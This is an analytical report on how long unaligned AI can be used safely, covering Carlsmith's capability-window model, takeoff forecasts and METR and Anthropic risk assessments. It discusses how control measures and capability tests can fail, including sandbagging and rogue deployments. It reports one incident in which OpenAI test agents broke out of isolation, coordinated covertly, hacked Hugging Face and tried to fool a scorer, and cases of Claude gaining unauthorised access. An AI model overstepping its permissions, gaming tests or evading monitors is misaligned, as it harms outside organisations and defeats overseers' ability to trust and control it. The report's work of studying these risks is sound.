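# How long unaligned AI could be used safely, and what must be done in that time

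## What it means to use an unaligned AI safely for a limited time

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, and the research field that works on it. Current methods do this imperfectly, and no developer can yet prove that a highly capable system has the aims it appears to have. In this report, an AI is unaligned if nobody knows that its aims match its developers' intentions. Such a system may be hostile or harmless, and no one can tell which.

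Many plans for advanced AI involve using unaligned systems for a time. While an AI cannot do great harm, or has good reason not to, people can use it to do the research and preparation that more dangerous systems will require. The window is the period when AI is useful enough to help with safety and people can still use it without catastrophe.

The catastrophe in question is usually loss of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it in the opening essay of *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, a series he began in 2025. An AI goes rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting what it can do or trying to escape from the computers it runs on. People lose control when AIs go rogue on such a scale, and people have so little success correcting them, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the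 planet and humans end up sidelined or dead. Many AIs with different aims could bring this about by going rogue separately, and they could go on fighting one another afterwards.

### Weakness and incentives

An unaligned AI can be safe to use if it is too weak to cause a catastrophe even when it tries. This safety from weakness depends on judging the AI's capabilities correctly, but not on knowing its motives. In the same way, a bank can employ a teller who would willingly empty the vault, as long as the teller can't open it.

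An AI is safe because of its incentives when it might succeed at rebelling but expects to do better by cooperating. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who considers hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of success. If it works, she will have about $10 million and live on the run under another name, and if it fails, the police might come after her. Whether she tries depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money if she has to live that way, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

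Carlsmith puts this in words. As an inequality, theft pays when

p × (V − C) − (1 − p) × L > S

where p is her chance of success, V the value of the money to her, C her distaste for what she must do to get it, L the badness of failure and S the value of simply carrying on with her job. Take some invented numbers: S is 1, V − C is 6 and L is 10. At even odds the left side comes to −2, and she stays at her desk. She would need a chance of about 69% before theft became worthwhile.

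The same calculation applies to an AI that plans ahead and cares about what happens in the world. The AI also needs enough time for power to be useful. If it has ten minutes to finish a coding task, breaking into other computers is hardly worth the trouble, even if the extra computing power would help. Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a great deal of useful intellectual work out of AIs that don't plan this way, or that care only about the short term.

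Relying on incentives requires knowing more about an AI than relying on its weakness does. An employer has to know roughly what an employee values, and a developer gets no protection from offering an AI something it does not care about. In practice people combine the two approaches with some moral education. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He faults much of the alignment debate for considering only the extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or restrictions that would contain an AI with the worst possible motives.

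### Carlsmith's model

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) offers a simple model for thinking about how long an arrangement like this can last. The model uses a single scale of AI capability, which covers both what a system can do and what its developer gives it access to. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has developed or deployed so far. It also has a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful AI it can develop and deploy safely. The arrangement is safe as long as the frontier stays within that range.

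Carlsmith compares the developer to an expedition exploring a dark cave. Parts of the cave are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, a rather weak flashlight, and whatever patience they have to stand still while the lamp works. The lamp represents safety progress, which extends the safety range. The flashlight represents risk evaluation, the ability to tell where that range ends, and the patience represents capability restraint.

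*AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, people and AIs advance the capabilities frontier, which provides better AI labour to advance it faster. In the safety loop, a developer uses AI that it can already use safely to improve safety, risk evaluation and the ability to restrain capabilities development. AIs might secure software against intruders, watch for rogue activity, forecast risks, help rivals reach agreements that each can verify, or do alignment research, the use Carlsmith considers most important. This work expands the safety range, meaning the capabilities the developer can handle safely, so the developer can then use a more capable AI to continue it.

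If AI speeds up capabilities research while safety research is still limited by the pace of human work, frontier capabilities will soon exceed the safety range. The safety loop therefore has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that restraint also holds back the safety loop, because the AI labour available to it stops improving when the frontier does.

### The sweet spot

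Somewhere along the scale there may be a range that Carlsmith calls the sweet spot. AIs in this range are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get them to apply their abilities to it. It must also be true that, given the countermeasures people have put in place, no attempt by these AIs to disempower humanity would have more than a trivial chance of success.

Whether an AI is weak enough to use safely depends partly on the world's defences, so better computer security or monitoring can widen the sweet spot without any change in the AI. AIs can help build those defences. There may also be several sweet spots, since an AI might be good enough to help negotiators before it is good enough to do research.

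If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for spending that time in the sweet spot. During an earlier pause, AI could give little help, and during a later one, people would be working beside systems that could already take over. He does not treat this case as decisive, because restraint may get easier with practice, and people have reason to doubt a developer who races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment. He also acknowledges that the sweet spot may be so narrow that developers pass straight through it, and that some people think it does not exist.

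Carlsmith calls the zone beyond the sweet spot the spicy zone, where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them not to choose to. In the sweet spot, safety depends only on AIs being too weak to do this. The window for using unaligned AI safely is somewhat wider, because it includes any part of the spicy zone where incentives still hold an unaligned AI back. Carlsmith's own condition for entering that zone is enough progress in shaping what AIs want, and he stresses that the danger there is a matter of degree. It grows as AIs gain more and easier routes to power, and as fewer of them would have to act together.

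### Why this safety runs out

Both kinds of safety diminish as an AI becomes more capable. Safety from the AI's weakness goes first, more or less by definition, because a more capable AI has more options, and blocking the options of an AI with superhuman strategies takes superhuman oversight. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also holds that keeping AIs in check becomes infeasible once they are capable enough. Safety from incentives lasts longer but also erodes. If the employee's chance of success rises from 50% to 95% and the other invented numbers stay the same, the left side of the inequality goes from −2 to 5.2 and she steals, although neither her character nor her job has changed. An AI that could take over easily and by many routes would no longer be deterred by fear of failure, and its scruples would count for less because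 it could pick a route that doesn't offend them. Its decision would then come down to whether it would rather have the world than what people offer it.

That extreme case is not inevitable. Carlsmith observes that by the time the first superintelligent AI arrives, many slightly weaker AIs will already have strengthened the world's defences, and they may be helping to watch the new system. He finds this only partly reassuring, because humanity would then depend on those other AIs as a check, and they might join forces against humanity or independently stop taking instructions.

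### Wentworth's objection

In a comment under Carlsmith's essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth questioned whether the model divides the problem correctly. He accepted its single scale of capability as "a reasonable conceit for a toy model", but was more troubled by the safety range, which could mean two things. It could mean the most capable AI that a company could deploy safely if it did everything right by current understanding, which in his view no company of more than about ten people has ever managed in a new field. Or it could mean the most capable AI that a real company, with its failures of coordination, can deploy and survive. Those levels could be very different. It is also unclear whose range is meant, since each developer has its own range and its own frontier, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

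Carlsmith replied that he had named these complications when he introduced the model. He did note in that earlier essay that one developer's caution may not help if another is careless, and that fear of a rival's gains can push each of them to take greater risks. A footnote there lists what the model leaves out, including that capability has many dimensions and that a developer who can proceed safely may still choose not to. He wrote that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one.

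That is a fair defence of a teaching device, but anyone estimating how long the window lasts has to add what it omits. Different kinds of capability are easier to add than multiple developers. Carlsmith notes that the model extends to many dimensions, with unsafe regions to avoid instead of a single limit, though an AI might then become expert at breaking into computers before it is much use as a researcher. The number of developers matters more. If a careful company can safely use systems up to some level and its rival can safely use only weaker ones, the window closes for both when the rival passes its own limit.

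### Time available and work required

A plan that relies on the window can succeed only if people and AIs finish the necessary alignment research, government measures and defences before the window closes. If together they work at a rate R, the total work divided by R must be no greater than the time the window stays open. More capable AI raises R, but it also brings the end of the window closer.

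Much of the time available depends on takeoff, the stretch of fast progress from AI that automates coding to AI far beyond human experts. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation by a forecasting group, marks out the stretch with milestones, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) sharpens the wording of the first:

- An Automated Coder fully automates software engineering at an AI company. The test is whether the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
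- A Superhuman AI Researcher automates the whole of AI research. It matches the best human researcher in research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

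In the AI Futures Project's model, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of capability to take less time than the one before. That can happen through research taste alone, if AIs get better at research faster than new ideas get harder to find. Runs of the model range from a takeoff that lasts months to one that stalls until more computing power arrives.

If nobody slows down, the speed of takeoff determines how much time is available. How far a careful developer can slow down depends on its lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. A company six months ahead can stop for about six months before the rival catches up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by the lead time available: ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two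 to nine months if a leading company has only its own lead. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarises a plan for a responsible leading company, assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months.

The work required depends on where the plan is meant to end. For many planners it ends in handoff, when people let AI manage further AI development and its risks without checking most of the work. Redwood Research includes in this work building and aligning the next generation of AIs, dealing with outside threats and making the strategic decisions. An AI given this work doesn't have to be perfect if it is good enough to make its successors better. But it can no longer be unaligned in any serious way, because by then no other safeguards constrain it.

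*Types of handoff to AIs* (2026), a draft from the AI Futures Project, separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. A programmer hands over trust by letting an AI write most of a codebase, knowing that it could plant security holes unnoticed, and hands over decisions by accepting whatever design the AI suggests. On the largest scale, people hand over trust when AIs could plausibly take over the world if they tried, which is also where Carlsmith's sweet spot ends. One commenter doubted that there is any such moment, because a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would say that the shareholders had at some point handed them trust. In the commenter's view, what matters is how many checks remain. The draft guesses, without much confidence, that those in charge of AI programmes will hand over trust too early and decisions too late. For a while, AIs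 able to seize control would still have to wait for human approval to fix problems that they could solve faster on their own.

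## Finding the points where the window opens and closes

The window opens when AI becomes capable enough to greatly speed up safety work (the opening point). It closes when AI becomes so capable that people can no longer rely on either its weakness or its incentives to keep it safe (the closing point). To plan around these points, a developer needs signs it can check, such as a measured speed-up in safety work or a capability test that its model fails, before it has trained a much stronger model.

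### When AI is useful enough

*AI 2040* is a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. The AI Futures Project offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the accompanying alignment roadmap, the window opens roughly when AI lets AI researchers work three times as fast. According to the roadmap's forecast, around this level AI will become very useful for reducing the gravest risks, and scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims while working towards them, will become a serious concern.

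At least one company has probably passed this marker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

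The estimate is a doubling of overall progress, while the marker is a tripling of labour, and doubling progress can take more than tripling labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, works out how the two relate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the algorithms. AI mainly speeds up the algorithms, so to double the overall pace it would have to make them improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have sped up by a factor of 4 to 9. Because researchers make the easy discoveries first, sustaining the new pace takes ever more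 labour, and Cotra arrives at a speed-up of about 10. She calls this figure very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

Under the same assumptions, tripling labour makes algorithms improve only about 1.7 times as fast and raises the overall pace by less than that. A company could therefore reach the opening point without its models visibly improving much faster than before.

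The roadmap's marker doesn't account for which kinds of work AI speeds up. Much AI research can be judged by a number, such as a benchmark score or the cost of a training run, and so can some safety research. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of alignment failure, such as privacy violations. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, trained models, and found fixes for all ten that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. But benchmarks measure failures that people already know how to recognise, and Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". If AI triples the speed of work that can be scored but hardly helps with the rest, a company will pass the marker while its hardest safety research continues at nearly the old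 pace.

An AI might also be able to help but choose not to. It could do excellent work on capabilities and slightly worse work on safety, spreading the difference over so many tasks that no single result looks suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats this as a separate threat, which it calls diffuse sandbagging.

Even the speed-up in labour is hard to measure. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of its models. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

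### Evidence that an AI is too weak

The roadmap puts the closing point at the highest capability level where control techniques still work. These techniques are safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, that should hold even if the AI is hostile. Beyond that level, either the AI can get past them or the burden of using them outweighs the value of its work.

To show that a model is still below the limit, evaluators list the routes by which it could cause a catastrophe, identify an ability that each route requires, and test whether the model has it. Lacking one required ability is enough to block a route. Anthropic (2025) used this argument in a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, but claimed strong reassurance only against harms that would require long, highly reliable work without detection.

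METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment. According to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report*, one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining that he was an evil Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

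Those findings come from a voluntary exercise. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. METR still stands by its conclusions.

A test is evidence that models are weak only while they fail it, so there is less such evidence as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models did so well on them that the tests could no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Evaluators can write harder tests, but a task that would take an expert weeks to do also takes a long time to build and check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI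 research were also getting harder to measure.

Failure on a test also means less if the model may be failing on purpose. A weak model that does badly is probably doing its best, but a stronger one may recognise the test and hide what it can do. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that its models may notice tests more often and have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that these abilities may change suddenly with scale. According to the digest *Covert Capabilities*, the company had only "moderate confidence" that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not reliably perform complex covert tasks. Evaluators may also overlook a route altogether, and a more capable AI may find more of the routes they missed.

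As tests of ability become less convincing, developers have to rely more on evidence about motives. Anthropic's August case rests on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others are about how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would prevent harm. If nobody knows an AI's aims, developers can rely only on the claims about ability and safeguards.

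The risk ratings have also risen slightly. According to the blogger's commentary, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence. In May, METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results was very low. But it found the company's evidence inadequate and relied partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. That last kind of evidence accumulates only after release, so a developer can't wait for it before releasing a model.

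In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. In early November, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, reads METR's assessment as a sign that the company had already met it.

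METR's review of the August report's misalignment section carries less weight. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They had only Anthropic's report to work from, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

### When incentives stop working

An AI strong enough to have some chance of taking over may still have a good deal to lose. Let C be the value to the AI of cooperating, T the value of a successful takeover and F the value of a failed one, where T is the highest and F the lowest. If the AI's chance of success is p, rebelling is worth p × T + (1 − p) × F on average. The AI cooperates as long as

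p × T + (1 − p) × F < C

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by T − F gives the threshold:

p < (C − F) / (T − F)

If C is 10, T is 100 and F is 0, the right side is 10/100, so the AI cooperates while its chance of success is below 10%. Under incentives, the window closes when the AI is capable enough for that chance to reach 10%. The same rule gives the 69% chance of success at which theft became worthwhile for Carlsmith's employee.

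Developers can raise the threshold by making cooperation more attractive. If C goes from 10 to 50, the AI needs a 50% chance of success before it rebels. But if a takeover is worth 1,000 to it and C is still 10, a 1% chance is enough. An AI that expects its developer to replace it soon, whatever it does, may value cooperating only slightly more than failing. C is then close to F, so the AI would rebel at almost any chance of success.

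Nobody can measure these payoffs. They have no natural unit, but doubling all three or adding 5 to each would still leave the threshold at 10%. The threshold is the chance of success at which the AI is indifferent between attempting a takeover and cooperating. In principle, people could find it by offering the AI gambles and seeing which it accepts. But no one can offer a real gamble on taking over the world, and an AI that would take one has strong reason to say no when asked about a hypothetical one. Evidence from one situation also may not apply to another, since an AI's aims may vary with its task or with what other AIs tell it.

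The AI also acts on its own estimate of p, which may be wrong. An overconfident AI could rebel and fail long before it had a real chance of succeeding. An AI that expects its chances to improve can cooperate now and rebel later, so good behaviour below the threshold is poor evidence of how the AI will behave above it.

### Whether there is a window at all

Some people who work on alignment think there is no window, because AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful enough. They argue that an AI able to solve alignment would have to understand the aims of AI systems better than the best human experts do. People's instructions are full of conflicts and gaps, and an AI that could resolve them sensibly through years of research could also examine its own aims and notice that they differed from its developers'. With that much skill and a machine's speed, it could already rebel or design a successor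 that could. Even if AI at some level could solve alignment but not rebel, developers would have trouble building an AI at exactly that level with current methods, and competition would push them past it.

*Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues for the same view using the idea of an "alignment-complete" problem, one that takes a great deal of hard human thought and whose solution would more or less solve alignment. It argues that safely automating that thought is itself alignment-complete, so people would have to do the hard part before they had a machine they could trust to do it.

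Commenters replied that the claim is true by definition, because any solution to alignment counts as alignment-complete. They also pointed out that people can split a hard problem into easier parts, as mathematicians break a proof into lemmas, and that checking work often takes less time than producing it. The author answered that a specialised AI could prove theorems for alignment researchers but could not understand what the research was for, so it could not contribute to the hardest part.

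Ryan Greenblatt conceded part of the argument in an exchange with another proponent of the no-window view. He does not claim that AIs too weak to rebel could fully automate safety research, and he wrote that AIs given all of that work would be able to take over almost by definition. But he thinks people may be able to get a lot of helpful work out of AIs they keep under control, including AIs that know they are misaligned. That work would help to align the next systems, which would be just capable enough to automate the research. He thinks these systems might be much easier to align than wildly superhuman ones. His opponent doubted that partial progress on alignment would make more capable systems any safer.

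The evidence from 2026 counts against the strongest form of the no-window view, that AI cannot contribute anything that matters until it is dangerous. If Cotra's estimate is even roughly right, AI was speeding up research labour several times over in the year METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. The comparison is imperfect, because her estimate runs to October and covers AI research in general. Still, Claude did useful safety work without taking over, producing fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure.

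Greenblatt's reply is harder to test. He and his opponent agree that full automation requires AI that could rebel, but disagree about whether help short of that would be enough. One commenter compared alignment to digging, where enough people with shovels can clear sand but will only expose any bedrock underneath. Claude's fixes were the kind of work that more labour can finish, since each had a benchmark to work towards. There may well be a window for securing software or fixing measurable failures, but none for the conceptual research that a safe handoff might depend on.

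### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several of its models with reduced safeguards. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. They found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

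The agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating but believed the scorer would reject it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents most often joined the attack to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version did not make the check they feared, and the attack did not raise their scores.

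Nobody could have predicted this by assigning values to C, T and F. The agents misjudged what the attack was worth, and some ended their own runs to gather information for the rest, so even knowing exactly what each agent stood to gain on its own task would have been misleading. In reasoning included in OpenAI's account, one agent recognised that the attack was arguably unauthorised and weighed that against its goal of finding a solution.

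The incident also exposed a weakness in testing one agent at a time. The agents divided up the work and shared discoveries and computing power, which OpenAI judged had made them far more capable together than any single agent. OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how far the agents were cooperating. A security alert finally led to the discovery on 19 July.

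But these agents were far from a capable conspiracy. They got in one another's way, and Greenblatt found that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation, which Redwood Research and METR carried out together, did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, a January case that came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on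 AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president discussed the OpenAI incident alongside patterns of risk across the industry.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe even if it were no more misaligned than OpenAI's agents. In September, he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would place the danger between March and September 2027.

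Amodei presents this as a worry, not a measured forecast, and a botnet would fall well short of the loss of control that Carlsmith describes. But people use the internet to monitor AI systems and to coordinate a response when something goes wrong. If AIs could take over the internet and keep control of it, their weakness would no longer offer much protection.

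## Estimating the length of the window from the speed of AI progress

The simplest estimate of the window's length assumes a single developer working at full speed. It leaves out rivals, who can shorten the window, and deliberate delay, which can lengthen it.

### The basic calculation

The estimate requires a unit of capability. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the longest task that an AI can complete about half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon is one doubling ahead of a model with a one-hour time horizon.

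If the window closes d doublings after it opens, and each doubling takes D months, the window lasts d × D months. For example, with four doublings of four months each, it lasts 16 months.

These inputs are illustrative, although there is some evidence for a D of about four months. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months among more recent models. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives two estimates from the AI Futures Project, 4 months from Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months from Eli Lifland.

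Nobody has measured d. Four doublings would take an AI from tasks that occupy a person for a week to tasks of about four months, but the closing point could be nearer than that or much further away. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removed about 1.6 doublings, or more than six months if each doubling takes four months. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* calls it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

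The pace may also change along the way. Suppose each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took. The first takes D months, the second D × r, the third D × r², and so on. The total is

D × (1 − r^d) / (1 − r)

With the same four doublings, starting at four months, the results in months are:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steady pace) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
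| 0.7 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

Acceleration shortens the window mostly at its end, when AI is most useful and most dangerous. At an r of 0.5, the last doubling takes two weeks, so a developer that needs a month to evaluate a new model would pass the closing point before it had the results. Only 3.5 of the 7.5 months remain after the first doubling, and by the roadmap's marker at least one company has probably already passed the opening point.

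The position of the closing point matters less when progress accelerates. A fifth doubling would add four months at a steady pace, about one month at an r of 0.7, and a week at 0.5. At an r of 0.7, the total never exceeds 13.3 months, however many doublings there are. No developer will reach unlimited capability in 13 months, so r has to rise eventually, and the formula is useful only over a small number of doublings.

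### What makes each doubling faster or slower

A gain in capability affects the next gain in two ways. Better AI does research faster, but researchers have already made the easier discoveries, so the next doubling takes more work. If one doubling multiplies the pace of research by g, and multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by h, then

r = h / g

Progress accelerates when g is larger than h.

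The pace of progress can depend heavily on computing power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the research labour that AI supplies, while the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work. If research needed only labour, g would be 2 and r would be 0.7. But if labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the labour alone multiplies the pace by only the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Then r is almost exactly 1, and progress continues at a steady pace despite the extra labour.

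A company could bring r back to 0.7 by also doubling its computing power for experiments, but it can't build data centres as quickly as it can start more copies of a model. An r of 0.5 is harder to reach. Even with no shortage of computing power, it would take either ideas never getting harder to find, or AI's research labour more than doubling each time.

The same reasoning applies to the parts of research that AI has not sped up. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa's *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* argues that this probably makes individual researchers more than twice as productive, though far less than eight times. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. One reader of his post had seen faster coding let people test more product ideas, but good ideas turned up about as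 often as before. On the other hand, if work other than coding took half of researchers' time and strictly limited their progress, they would have no use for more than about twice as much code. Since they are merging eight times as much, either that limit is looser than it seems or much of the new code has little value.

### Published takeoff estimates

The AI Futures Model first estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive. It originally based this estimate on time horizons. The August update added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters prefer coding uplift. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles, then project it forward to the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

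The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that progress from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI takes 1.5 years at full speed. The figure is only an example, meant to show how a regulator might set a limit on risk, and the group says it is highly uncertain about takeoff speed. Takeoff is faster in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, where superintelligence arrives within about a year of coding being fully automated.

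Both estimates are for a different period than the window. The window probably opens before the Automated Coder, since that requires only that researchers work three times as fast, and control may fail before AI surpasses the best experts at everything. The window could therefore be longer or shorter than 18 months even if the example is exactly right.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought start from a later point, assuming that AI has fully automated AI research. They ask how much progress would follow from better software, without more computing power. They think it about 60% likely that more than three years of progress at the recent rate would take less than one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten years of progress would. If a doubling takes four months at the ordinary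 rate, three years contain nine doublings. If those nine took 12 months, four doublings would take a little over five months.

Their answer depends on how much full automation speeds up research at first, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Their central guess on the second point is that doubling all the research effort so far would produce 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, so each doubling takes about 1.8 times as much work as the last. If AI's labour also doubles each time, r is about 0.9, and progress accelerates only mildly. Much of the compression would then have to come from the jump in pace when AI takes over the research, which makes D smaller from the start.

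Ryan Greenblatt had forecast that AI would speed up progress much less in 2026, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With that speedup and no further acceleration, the 16-month example gives a window of about 12 to 14 months.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November, METR estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic was well above Greenblatt's range. Its main public evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the index rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

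That interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

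A doubled pace, taken at face value, halves D. If doublings took four months at the old pace, they now take two, and the example window shrinks from 16 months to 8. With an r of 0.7, the window shrinks to about five months, and with 0.5, to just under four. If the pace rose only 1.4 times, METR's lower figure, the steady-pace window would last about 11 months.

The estimate is much weaker evidence about r. Progress could be twice as fast because AI is steadily speeding up its own development, or because researchers made a few large discoveries that will not recur. Anthropic gave the second explanation for an earlier jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as "confidently" attributing the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human research, after interviewing the people involved. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes how an even earlier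 acceleration across the industry coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of Epoch's four measures, which allowed models only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools, showed no acceleration.

METR thinks the current acceleration is different, and guesses that perhaps 80% of it is due to AI, though other causes probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Scores from Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to explain the data as a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz notes that data from public models alone could be explained that way.

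If AI is causing the acceleration, the acceleration may compound. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating this compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the part of the evidence that bears most directly on r.

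The window may also be longer than the headline figure implies. The benchmarks contain well-specified tasks, and models already score near the maximum on many of them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". The assessment also did not establish how much of the extra speed goes into safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company ended that check before METR reached a conclusion.

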